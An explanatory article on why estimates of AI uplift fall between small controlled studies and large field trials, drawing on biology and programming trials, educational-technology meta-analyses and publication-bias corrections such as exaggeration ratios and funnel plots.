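# Why measured uplift from AI assistance shrinks between controlled studies and real use

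## What an uplift estimate measures and four reasons it can fall

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes people's performance compared with a stated alternative, such as an ordinary internet search. Researchers measure it by giving the system to some people, withholding it from others and comparing how well the two groups do. Employers use the estimates to decide whether to buy a tool. Governments and AI developers use them to judge, among other things, whether a model would help an amateur do something dangerous. Early, small or tightly controlled studies often find large effects, while effects in bigger trials or ordinary use are often smaller.

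Two biology studies from February 2026 reported very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on hard biology problems at a computer. Those with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices at a laboratory bench over eight weeks and found no significant gain from LLMs. Of the novices with LLMs, 5.2% completed the core procedures, compared with 6.6% of those without.

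*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls "uplift" a misnomer because the word suggests improvement, while some trials find no change and in others people do worse with AI. An uplift figure also means little unless the reader knows what the AI was compared with. A chatbot that helps a great deal when people have no other resources may add little for someone who already has a search engine and a good textbook.

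### How a trial produces the figure

Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign people, or sometimes tasks, to a group with AI or to a control group that works under a comparison condition. People who choose to use AI tend to differ from those who don't, and may already be more motivated or better at the job. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, so researchers can attribute the remaining difference in results between the groups to the AI.

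These trials are broadly either controlled studies, where recruited participants do set tasks under the researcher's conditions, or field trials, where people do their own work or schooling in its usual setting. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), control makes it easier to isolate a cause, but a real workplace gives better grounds for expecting the result to hold elsewhere.

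Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so every estimate carries some error from chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses that error as a range. If researchers ran the same trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges they calculated would contain the true effect. In laboratory work, Hong and colleagues found that the completion rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data fit both an AI that cuts completion by three quarters and one that more than doubles it, so the lack of a significant gain does not show that there was no gain.

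Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. It depends on the number of participants and, for pass-or-fail outcomes, on how many of them succeed. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. The procedures were far harder to complete than planned. At the control group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so it would have missed a real effect of that size nearly two times in three.

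### Three scales that do not line up

Researchers report uplift on at least three scales. The first, the standardized mean difference (SMD, also written d or g), is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If students with AI average 66 on a test, students without it average 60 and the standard deviation is 12, the SMD is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine results from a test marked out of 20 with results from one marked out of 100. But it also makes the SMD depend on the spread, so the same six-point difference gives an SMD of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 24.

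The risk ratio, a term from medicine, is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. If 20 people in 100 succeed with AI and 10 in 100 succeed without it, the risk ratio is 2. The ratio is also 2 if the rates are 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, though that difference may matter much less. If half the control group succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 2, however good the tool is.

Readers often confuse the risk ratio with the odds ratio. The risk ratio compares the share of each group that has an event, while the odds ratio compares the number who have it with the number who don't in each group. In a training example from Cochrane (2022), an organization that reviews health research, an event occurs in two of ten treated people and five of ten untreated people, so the risk ratio is 0.4 and the odds ratio is 0.25. The same confusion affects the headline figure for the biology questions.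 Zhang and colleagues describe novices with LLMs as "4.16× more accurate", but the interval they attach, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold, which is still a large effect.

Trials of AI at work often report a percentage change in time. A task that takes 50 minutes without AI and 40 with it shows a 20% reduction, which is the same as completing 25% more tasks per hour. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated, from a trial with 96 Google engineers, that AI features cut time on a complex programming task by about 21%, with a wide interval. Uplift can also be negative. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the AI evaluation group METR, found that 16 developers took 19% longer on tasks where they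 could use AI, although they had forecast a 24% saving.

The same effect can look very different on different scales. Suppose AI cuts the average time for a task from 100 minutes to 80, and individual times in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 minutes. The time saved is 20% and the SMD is 0.8. If the researchers instead count who finishes within 90 minutes, the success rate rises from about 34% to 66%, a risk ratio of 1.9. In a workplace where jobs vary more in length, the standard deviation might be 100 minutes. If the tool still cuts the average from 100 minutes to 80, the SMD is only 0.2, so a comparison of SMDs would suggest that three quarters of the effect had vanished even though the time saved is the same. Converting between the scales requires the spread or the baseline success rate, and published summaries often leave these out.

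### Averages of studies, and averages of averages

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. In the usual procedure, as described by Cochrane, reviewers convert every study's effect to one scale and then take a weighted average, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. If a small study with weight 1 has a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.8 and a larger one with weight 3 has an SMD of 0.2, the pooled estimate is 0.35. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies of AI coding assistants and programmers' productivity in this way and got an SMD of 0.33.

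A second-order meta-analysis synthesizes existing meta-analyses, or the studies pooled from them. Schmidt and Oh (2013), in *Methods for second order meta-analysis and illustrative applications*, specify that the meta-analyses should be statistically independent, since a study that appears in several of them would otherwise count several times. Pooling at either level reduces the error due to chance, but not an error that the original studies share. If most of them overstate the effect, their average will too, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

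### Offering a tool and using it

Suppose an employer offers an AI tool to 100 people. Sixty use it and gain 10 points each on some measure of output, while the other forty ignore it and gain nothing. The average gain is 6 points among everyone offered the tool, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect, and 10 points among those who used it, which they call the complier average causal effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting both because they inform different decisions. An employer paying for 100 licenses needs the average across everyone offered the tool, while someone deciding whether to use it is better served by the average among users.

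A randomized trial directly measures the effect of offering people the tool. If the offer raises average performance by 6 points and 60% of people take it up, researchers can estimate the effect of using the tool by dividing 6 by 0.6, which gives 10 points. This assumes that the offer changes performance only through use and that no one in the control group has the tool. Comparing users with non-users is no substitute, because people choose whether to use the tool. Use in the control group also narrows the measured gap. If 20% of the control group find the tool themselves and gain the same 10 points, the gap falls from 6 points to 4, even though the tool is just as effective.

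### Four reasons for a fall

When a controlled study reports a large uplift and a later trial reports a small one, the early result may have been wrong, but there are three other possible explanations.

Inflation means that the first estimate was too high. Estimates from small studies vary widely around the true effect, and those that are high by chance are more likely to be published, which is known as publication bias. A flawed comparison can also inflate the estimate, for instance when people in the control group become discouraged because they know that others have the better tool.

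When the target effect changes between studies, they measure different things, and both may be correct. The target effect is the effect a study is meant to estimate, defined by the people, the tool, the alternative it is compared with, the outcome and the period. A study of novices writing a short program and one of experts maintaining a large one have different targets even if both use the same chatbot. Studies can also differ in the date they are meant to describe. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate how well users do with AI now and how well they would do a few years after a model's release, once they had learned to use it.

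Dilution is a real loss of effect between having a tool and finishing the work. People forget the tool or use it poorly, or they finish their own part sooner but the work then waits for someone else's approval. Dilution is sometimes hard to distinguish from a changed target. A workable test is to imagine that everyone used the tool well and nothing downstream held up the work. The part of the effect that would return is dilution, and the rest of the loss comes from the change of people, tasks or alternative.

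Downward bias means that the later study's estimate is too low. It is easy to overlook because a trial in a realistic setting seems more trustworthy. When METR (2026) repeated its developer trial with newer tools, some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. The estimated reduction in time was 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, and both intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates likely to understate the true effect.

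A hypothetical example shows how the four reasons can add up. A small controlled study finds that AI cuts the time to write a report by 40%, and a later field trial at a firm finds a cut of 10%. Suppose we could run every study in between, and that each percentage is a share of the time a report takes without AI.

| Invented study or quantity | Time saved | Lost since the line above | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
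| Small controlled study | 40% | – | – |
| Very large repeat of the same study | 30% | 10 points | Inflation |
| Same design, with the firm's own staff and documents | 20% | 10 points | Change in the target effect |
| True effect of offering the tool at the firm | 15% | 5 points | Dilution |
| Field trial's reported result | 10% | 5 points | Downward bias |

The effect is diluted because staff use the tool on only three reports in four. The last study's estimate is also biased downward because people in the control group quietly use the tool on one report in four, which saves them 5% and shrinks the measured gap. Of the 30 points lost, 10 come from an error in the first study, 5 from an error in the last, and 15 from real differences. The firm's best estimate of the effect of offering the tool is 15%, a figure that appears in neither published study. It could expect 20% if staff used the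 tool on every report. In real cases, some components may raise the effect while others lower it, for example if the model improves or users become more skilled.

The shares also depend on how one calculates them. In the table, dilution removes a quarter of a 20% effect, or 5 percentage points. If it were applied before the change of target, it would remove a quarter of a 30% effect, or 7.5 points. A similar problem arose in research on nudges, which are light-touch changes such as a reworded letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials from academic journals with trials by two units that test nudges for American government agencies. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the government trials. The paper's model attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low power, and most of the rest to differences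 between the nudges. But an earlier version of the paper (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) found that statistical power alone could account for the whole gap, and that the features of the nudges and trials, considered without power, could account for two thirds of it. The explanations overlap because nudges delivered in person tend to have smaller samples and may also work better. The government trials were also not exact replications of the academic ones, so any model would leave some uncertainty about the split.

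Evidence on AI mostly has the same limitation. In the programming meta-analysis, Maier and colleagues report a pooled SMD of 0.73 for controlled studies, 0.19 for studies in companies and 0.01 for open-source projects. These figures come from different studies, with different developers and tools, so they may not show a single effect shrinking as conditions become more realistic. The outcomes differ as well: nine of the 14 studies measured time to complete a task, four counted commits (saved changes to a codebase) and one counted lines of code. The two biology studies are just as hard to compare, since one scored answers and the other scored physical work with cells and DNA. To measure a fall directly, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to set tasks or to their ordinary work, each with and without the same AI, and score both in the same way. Comparisons of controlled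 and field results rarely have that design, so estimates of the fall are usually rough.

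## What happened to effect sizes in educational technology

Since microcomputers reached schools in the late 1970s, researchers have run thousands of experiments on whether students learn more with digital technology. This record is much longer than the one for AI at work, and long enough to compare small studies with large ones and careful reviews with careless ones. The average gain across published reviews is about a third of a standard deviation, while large randomized trials of school programs average 0.06 standard deviations. The two figures cover different programs, so the gap between them does not show how much any one tool's effect shrinks in ordinary schools. Comparisons within the literature are better evidence of why effects shrink.

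### How a review of reviews works

*Effects of Technology on Students' Achievement* (Tamim, 2009) is a second-order meta-analysis of whether students in face-to-face classrooms achieve more with technology than with little or none. Tamim found 37 existing meta-analyses, which together covered 1,253 different studies and about 130,300 participants.

Many of those studies appeared in more than one meta-analysis, and counting them repeatedly would distort the result. Suppose one meta-analysis pools 20 studies that average 0.2, and two others both pool the same 10 studies, which average 0.8. Weighting each meta-analysis by its number of studies gives 0.5, but counting the shared studies only once gives 0.4. Tamim compared the meta-analyses' lists of studies and kept 25 that overlapped little. They still covered 1,055 of the 1,253 studies.

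Tamim then combined the 25 averages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The overall effect was 0.315 when Tamim judged precision by the number of participants in the underlying studies, and 0.333 using the number of studies in each review. The version that Tamim and colleagues published in a journal in 2011 gives 0.35. As a check, Tamim also directly pooled 574 individual study effects from the 13 meta-analyses that reported enough detail, which gave 0.304.

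Pooling averages and re-pooling individual effects gave similar overall figures, but averages hide how much individual results vary. When Tamim judged precision by the number of studies, the 25 averages differed no more than chance would explain, while the 574 individual effects varied far more. For example, if the true effects in a pool of studies averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the technology would make students do worse in about three of every ten studies. If 25 reviewers each drew 36 studies at random from that pool, the true averages of their samples would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Almost all of those averages would be positive, so someone who saw only the reviews might conclude that technology reliably helps.

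### Older averages of about a third

Later syntheses of the same kind reached similar figures. *Technology-enhanced mathematics instruction* (Young, 2017) combined 19 meta-analyses, covering 663 studies and about 141,700 participants, and found an average effect of 0.38. The Commonwealth of Learning's *Technology Application in Teaching and Learning*, which summarizes a 2022 review of 131 meta-analyses, reports average effects of 0.34 to 0.41 for technology in ordinary classrooms, 0.38 to 0.47 for courses that mix classroom and online teaching, and 0.16 for fully online courses.

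The agreement among the three syntheses is less reassuring because their averages probably include many of the same studies, along with any errors in them. All three draw on overlapping decades of research, and Tamim co-wrote the Commonwealth of Learning review.

The averages also mix very different comparisons. In *Learning activities in technology-enhanced learning*, Sailer, Maier and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them, using 45 effects from 28 meta-analyses of higher education. They classified what students did in the groups with and without technology into four levels. At the lowest level, students only read, watch or listen. At the second, they handle the material, for instance by highlighting it. At the third, they produce something new, such as an explanation or a solution, and at the highest they do so together.

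Sailer and colleagues counted a technology as a substitute if both groups worked at the same level and the technology gave no extra support, as when students read a text on a screen instead of on paper. In other comparisons, the activity stayed the same but the software added help, such as feedback. In still others, the technology moved students up a level, perhaps from watching a demonstration to solving a problem in a simulation. Substitution made no substantial difference to what students learned. They learned more when the technology added support suited to the activity or made a more demanding activity possible.

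If that is right, an average "effect of technology" depends partly on how many studies of each kind the reviewers find. The Commonwealth of Learning review similarly concluded that researchers can learn very little from comparing classrooms that use any technology with classrooms that use none, and recommended comparing different uses of the same tool.

### AI and learning, before and after adjustment

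In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) re-pooled 1,840 individual effects from 67 meta-analyses of AI and learning. Dozens of reviews in this literature report large average gains, but Bartoš and colleagues found strong evidence of severe publication bias. To adjust for it, they estimated what the average effect would be if null and negative results were as likely to be published as positive ones. The adjusted standardized mean difference (SMD) was 0.196, about a third of the unadjusted figure, which must therefore have been about 0.6.

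The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, runs from 0.000 to 0.323. The lower end is zero because the method averages over many statistical models, including some in which AI has no average effect, and the data did not rule those models out.

This interval concerns only the average across studies. The prediction interval is more useful to a school choosing a tool, because it gives the range in which the true effect in a new study or setting would probably fall. Here it runs from −1.521 to 1.908. If true effects followed a bell curve, this width would imply a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 and a negative effect in about four new settings out of ten. An SMD of 1.9 would lift the average student above about 97% of the comparison group. Such a large effect is implausible for any classroom tool, so some of the spread probably comes from flawed studies.

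Bartoš and colleagues found no features that reliably predicted a benefit. Studies published before and after 2023 did not differ substantially either, even though ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. In a passage quoted in the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, they say it is plausible that AI helps people learn, but they consider the existing studies too uninformative to support concrete recommendations.

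*A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes*, presented in April 2026, combines 12 meta-analyses of chatbots in formal education and reports a much higher SMD of 0.74 overall and 0.67 for cognitive learning. Part of the difference may be real, since chatbots are only one kind of AI. But 0.74 is not far from the unadjusted 0.6, and a weighted average of published averages carries forward any selection in the underlying studies. Some of the 12 meta-analyses also reported their sample sizes incompletely or gave no reason for their choice of statistical model. More than 80% of the variation in overall learning effects was beyond what chance would produce, so the average poorly predicts the effect in a particular classroom.

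Meta-analyses still report large average effects, such as the 0.80 in a new one by Gülsen Gençdal and Nazım Çoğaltay. In *Why This AI Meta-Analysis Tells Us Less Than It Seems*, Pedro (2026) considers the review itself solid but doubts the result, because many studies in the field are small and short and use tests that the researchers wrote themselves. The review also treats tutoring systems, adaptive learning platforms and generative AI as a single treatment, which Pedro compares to studying "transport" by pooling bicycles and airplanes.

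Incentives to publish positive results may explain some of this. According to The Hechinger Report's *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (2026), Patrick O'Neill, a professor at an Indiana community college, audited a sample of AI meta-analyses and the studies behind them. He found that two-thirds of calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. Some of the pooled studies were almost certain to find a benefit. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI outscored students who had no study sessions.

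A journal has also retracted a widely cited meta-analysis of ChatGPT that it published in May 2025. In an earlier reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, other researchers found no evidence of an effect once they adjusted for selective publication.

Adjusting for publication bias does not always shrink an estimate so much. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026) is a living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning, updated as new studies appear. It put the probability of publication bias at only 27% and the adjusted SMD at 0.50, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.72. A small average also need not come from a bias correction. In programming, Maier and colleagues found a small effect on learning but no sign of publication bias, and the estimate stayed between 0.06 and 0.21 whichever single study they left out. Both reviews address a narrower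 question than Bartoš and colleagues did, which makes their averages easier to interpret, though the interval for mathematics is still wide.

### Which studies and reviews report smaller effects

*A study of meta-analyses reporting quality in the large and expanding literature* scored 52 meta-analyses of educational technology, published between 1988 and 2017, on 22 aspects of method and reporting. Those with higher scores tended to report smaller average effects. Tamim had found the same among the 25 reviews in the earlier synthesis, where reviews that covered the literature more inclusively also reported smaller effects. These are correlations, and better reviews may also have covered different technologies. Still, publication bias and poor study design would produce this pattern, because searching for unpublished work and excluding weak designs usually lowers the average estimate.

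The design of the original studies matters too. Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, analyzed 645 evaluations of reading, mathematics and science programs from 12 reviews. Effects were roughly twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents, in small trials as in large ones, and on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. The difference between tests arises partly because a researcher's own test tends to stay close to what the program taught. Studies without random assignment also reported larger effects than randomized ones.

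These factors partly overlap, because a small study is also more likely to use the researcher's own test. Multiplying the factors together and dividing a published result by eight would therefore be a mistake. Based on the study, if a small trial reports an SMD of 0.4 and nothing else is known about it, 0.2 is a more reasonable guess for a large trial.

Researchers can't yet fully explain why small trials report larger effects. Slavin and Smith (2009) examined 185 studies of mathematics programs and found that effect sizes differed much more between small and large studies than between randomized and matched ones. Neitzel, Pellegrini and colleagues (2018) then looked at reading and mathematics studies accepted by the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government body that vets education research. They controlled for research design, level of assignment, type of program and type of outcome, and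 effects still fell as samples grew.

They considered several explanations, including publication bias, weaker methods and "superrealization", in which researchers running a small study can support teachers in ways nobody could afford across a school district. None of these explained the whole pattern, alone or together.

If publication bias explains a small study's large effect, the true effect was never as large as reported (inflation). If superrealization explains it, the students did gain that much, but a larger program gives teachers less help and loses some of the benefit (dilution). In that case, a school that could pay for the same level of support might reasonably hope for more than the large trials show. Readers cannot tell the two explanations apart from sample size alone.

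Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) found that evaluations commissioned or carried out by a program's developers reported substantially larger effects than independent ones. They also found evidence against the explanation that the programs in the developers' evaluations simply worked better.

### Large trials

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, collected 141 randomized trials with more than 1.2 million students. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), which funds trials in English schools, had commissioned some of them, and the evaluation center of the US Department of Education had commissioned the rest. The trials tested all kinds of teaching programs, with and without technology, and the average effect on achievement was 0.06 standard deviations.

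Individual trials were often too imprecise to be very informative. The average confidence interval was 0.30 wide, so a trial with the average result would have an interval from about −0.09 to 0.21, which includes both slight harm and a gain worth paying for. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real effect with how well they fit no effect. A factor of 1 favors neither, and the median was 0.56, which weakly favors no effect.

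They suggested three explanations: the earlier research behind the programs was unreliable, the programs were poorly designed or implemented, or the programs worked but the trials were too small to detect their effect.

Camilla Nevill, the EEF's head of evaluation, replied for the funder in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, disputing the word "uninformative". By the original paper's definition, the word fits 40% of the trials (57% before the researchers corrected the figure). Most EEF trials compare a program with whatever schools already do, so finding no difference may mean that both work equally well. The trials also record costs, other outcomes and how schools carried out the program.

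Nevill argues that greater precision would also be very expensive. Under reasonable assumptions, a trial would need more than 800 schools to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and including that many might mean accepting poorer implementation.

That defense is reasonable for individual trials, but it does not make the average larger. If the trials are independent and similar in precision, averaging 141 of them cuts the chance error to about a twelfth of that in a single trial, so 0.06 is a fairly precise figure for this set of programs. Nevill accepts that effects in education are often smaller than researchers used to think, and expects that removing low-quality studies from the EEF's research summaries will reduce their estimates "across the board".

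Results from trials of technology itself vary more. Dynarski and colleagues (2007) tested 16 reading and mathematics software products for the US Department of Education. They randomly assigned 439 teachers in 132 schools to use a product or to teach as usual. After a year, students' test scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Pane and colleagues (2014) tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course that combines a textbook with tutoring software, in 147 schools in seven US states. They found no significant effect in the first year. In the second year, high school students in the program scored about 0.20 standard deviations higher than those in comparison schools. Teachers may have needed a year to learn to use the program, in which case a one-year trial would have understated its potential effect. The main comparison in the software trial ended after one year, so its null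 result may partly reflect the same problem.

Cognitive Tutor is an intelligent tutoring system, software that tracks what each student knows and adjusts its exercises, hints and feedback. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 effects from 18 studies of such systems in US schools, all of which had designs that met the What Works Clearinghouse's standards. The average effect size was 0.271, well above the 0.06 for large trials of all kinds.

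Earlier reviews of tutoring systems mostly found larger average effects. VanLehn (2011), a review that Leite and colleagues discuss, found an effect of 0.76 for systems that help at each step of a problem. The comparison was with no tutoring, which mostly meant students reading a text and solving problems without feedback. But Kulik and Fletcher (2016) found 0.62 against ordinary classroom teaching, so a weak alternative cannot be the only reason for the high figures.

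Effect sizes seem to depend on both the type of test and the length of the study. Kulik and Fletcher found an effect of 0.73 on locally made tests and only 0.13 on standardized ones. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2013) found that the effect of mathematics tutors was 0.52 in short studies, 0.06 in studies lasting a semester and −0.02 in those lasting a year or more.

Other reviews found a much weaker pattern. Ma and colleagues (2014) reported almost the same effect on both types of test, 0.41 and 0.42, and in Kulik and Fletcher's review, effects were only 0.13 larger in short studies than in longer ones. The reviews grouped studies differently and covered different students, which may explain some of the disagreement. There is good reason to discount results from short studies or homemade tests, but these reviews don't provide a reliable percentage to discount them by.

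### What carries over to AI tools

A November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford covers 52 studies of AI in education that were designed well enough to support causal claims, which is enough to check some of these patterns directly. Four of the largest trials of tools for students had quite different results.

| What students received | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutor added to a mathematics practice platform, United States | 6,997 students in grades 6–8 | No overall gain on a delayed test |
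| Lessons with Google's Gemini Guided Learning for eight weeks, Sierra Leone | 1,423 students in grades 7–8 | Mathematics scores 0.258 standard deviations higher |
| Personalized AI messages in an online economics course, Türkiye | 28,833 undergraduates | Modest gain at midterm, no significant gain on the final exam |
| AI feedback on writing over a school year, Brazil | About 19,000 students in 178 schools | Significantly higher essay scores |

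A large trial can find a real gain. The trials in the United States and Sierra Leone differed in what they added to existing teaching. The American students already had a practice platform, and the AI tutor slowed them down, so they completed fewer questions. In Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons, with objectives they had set, students working in pairs and class discussion. The comparison group had standard lessons. The gain in Sierra Leone came from this combination, and a school that only gave students access to Gemini could get a very different result.

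The US trial also complicates the pattern that Sailer and colleagues found. Its AI tutor offered hints and explanations, the sort of added support that should enrich an activity, yet overall learning did not improve. Walker and colleagues find more promise in AI that explains material or guides practice than in AI that produces the work, but some well-designed studies of explanatory tools also found no benefit. The distinction between replacing and enriching an activity helps in choosing what to test but does not predict the outcome by itself.

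Judging by the record of educational technology, a new AI tool will probably show a smaller effect in a large independent trial than in a small, short study run by its developer with a test the developer wrote. How much smaller depends on the tool, the students and the teaching it replaces. The adjusted average of 0.196 is of little help in predicting the effect of a single tool, because the prediction interval around it runs from serious harm to very large benefit.

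The evidence also lags behind the technology. Some of the studies that Walker and colleagues review, including the Brazilian trial, are older than ChatGPT, and the later ones use OpenAI models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Newer models might explain material better or make fewer mistakes, but they might also make it easier for students to have AI do their work. Bartoš and colleagues found no substantial difference between studies from before and after 2023, so a better model does not guarantee more learning. However, that comparison cannot show how models released since then would affect learning.

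Applying these figures to AI at work is harder still, because studies in education often measure what students can do after the tool is gone. In one trial that Walker and colleagues include, about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye practiced mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Students who used it through an ordinary chat interface got better grades on the practice problems, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without GPT-4. A study of workplace productivity would measure performance on the practice problems instead of the exam, since employees usually keep their tools, so it could report a gain where an educational study reports a loss. An employer who used the 0.06 average for school programs to predict the effect of an AI tool could badly underestimate how much it helps people while they are using it.

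## Checking an estimate for small samples and selective publication

Small trials tend to report larger effects than big ones, partly because a small study's result reaches statistical significance only if the estimate is large. Estimates from well-run small studies are right on average, but anyone who sees mainly the significant ones sees mainly overestimates. Statisticians have several ways to correct for this in a set of studies, but each depends on a guess about which results are missing.

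### Why a significant result from a small study is too large

Suppose an AI tool truly raises performance by an SMD of 0.2, and researchers test it with 20 people per group. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is then about √(2/20), or 0.32. By convention, a result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a gain in this study must reach about 0.62 to be significant, more than three times the true effect. That holds even if the researchers randomize properly, measure carefully and report everything.

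With 500 people per group, the standard error is 0.06 and the threshold for significance is about 0.12. An estimate equal to the true effect now counts as significant, and so do many estimates below it.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. It is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. For a true SMD of 0.2, their formula gives these results:

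| People per group | Standard error | Smallest significant gain | Power | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 10% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 29% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 52% | 1.4 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 89% | 1.1 |

With 20 people per group, about one significant result in 20 would even point the wrong way, suggesting that a helpful tool does harm.

Gelman and Carlin give the example of a published study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of about 8 points. Polls showed that voters had barely shifted during that campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had 6% power. A statistically significant estimate would on average be 9.7 times too large, and it would have the wrong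 sign about a quarter of the time.

The assumed true effect has to come from outside the study. If researchers use the study's own estimate, a small study with a significant result will look adequate, because only a large estimate could have been significant. The exaggeration ratio is an average over imagined repeats of a study, so dividing a particular result by it does not give the true effect.

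Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use these calculations himself because he prefers not to summarize results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised, since Gelman's paper with Carlin recommends them quite forcefully. The calculations are still a quick way to check whether a study could give a realistic answer.

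### How selection biases a whole literature

Small studies would not bias an average if researchers published all of them, since the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out. Suppose 1,000 teams each test the tool above with 20 people per group, and about 97 get a significant result. If journals publish all of those but only a tenth of the rest, the published studies average about 0.43, more than twice the true effect. Under the same rule, studies with 500 people per group would average 0.21, because most of them are significant. Selection can also happen without journals, because researchers often don't write up null results (the file-drawer problem).

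The earlier comparison of academic and government nudges shows this happening in real trials. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of every trial the two government units had run, so selective publication could not affect the government results. Their final sample had 126 government trials and 26 academic papers. The median treatment group had 10,006 people in the government trials and 484 in the papers.

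The academic papers showed clear signs of selective publication. DellaVigna and Linos took the strongest result in each paper and divided the estimate by its standard error. This ratio was between 1.96 and 2.96, just above the threshold for significance, in nine papers, and between 0.96 and 1.96 in only two. The government trials showed no such jump at the threshold, and the smaller ones did not report larger effects.

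The pair estimated from this pattern that papers with no significant result were a tenth as likely to appear as papers with at least one. Without that selection, the average academic effect would have been 3.9 percentage points instead of 8.7, compared with 1.4 in the government trials. Selection explains 66% of the gap in one version of the model. It explains 77% in another version that also accounts for the features of the nudges, which explain about 20%. The headline figure of about 70% is therefore approximate. The 66% estimate has a standard error of 26 points, so the true share could plausibly be a fifth or nearly all of the gap.

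DellaVigna and Linos also used the model to separate the roles of sample size and selection. They simulated nudges as effective as those in the government trials and calculated the average effect a reader would see, in percentage points:

| | Samples as large as in the government trials | Samples as small as in the academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| All trials published | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| Selective publication | 2.43 | 3.35 |

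Small samples alone did not change the average. Selective publication raised it even when the trials were large, and most when they were small.

Critics have disputed what the comparison measures. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the statistics blog Data Colada, argue in *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) that the academic average includes invalid tests and combines results that are not comparable. In a response, DellaVigna and Linos called the criticisms "largely fair".

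*Scaling Nudges* (2025) offers a different explanation for part of the gap, based on 123 nudge trials and two large trials of messages encouraging vaccination. Effects were smaller among people with little initial motivation and when researchers measured the outcome broadly. For example, a reminder that gets people to switch clinics raises the new clinic's count but not the total number of people vaccinated. If academic and government trials differ in these ways, some of the gap arises because they measure different effects, not because the academic estimates are inflated. The jump at the significance threshold is still hard to explain without selection, but it is much less certain how much of the gap selection explains.

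### What the corrections assume

Most reviewers can't obtain a complete set of trials, so they have to infer what is missing from the studies they have. They usually start with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies cluster near the top, and small ones scatter widely below. The scatter should be about even on both sides if nothing is missing, but one of the bottom corners will be empty if small studies with weak results went unpublished. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by regressing effect size on standard error. A slope clearly different from zero means that small studies report different effects from large ones.

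A test for funnel plot asymmetry cannot show why small and large studies find different effects. In a simulation on Data Colada, 100 studies had true effects that averaged 0.6. The simulated researchers could partly guess how large each effect was, and they recruited more people when they expected a small one. The funnel plot was badly lopsided even though every study was published.

Crystal Prison Zone (2017), another methods blog, replied that the problem shrinks if reviewers group studies with similar methods and participants, since researchers are unlikely to guess the remaining differences in advance. This is sensible advice when there are enough similar studies, but it does not help if small studies deliver a stronger treatment. In the education evaluations that Cheung and Slavin reviewed, the average effect was 0.38 in studies with up to 100 students and 0.11 in those with at least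 3,000, according to HuffPost's *Experiments*. Closer support from researchers in the small studies could account for part of that difference, and a funnel plot would show the same slope whether or not it did.

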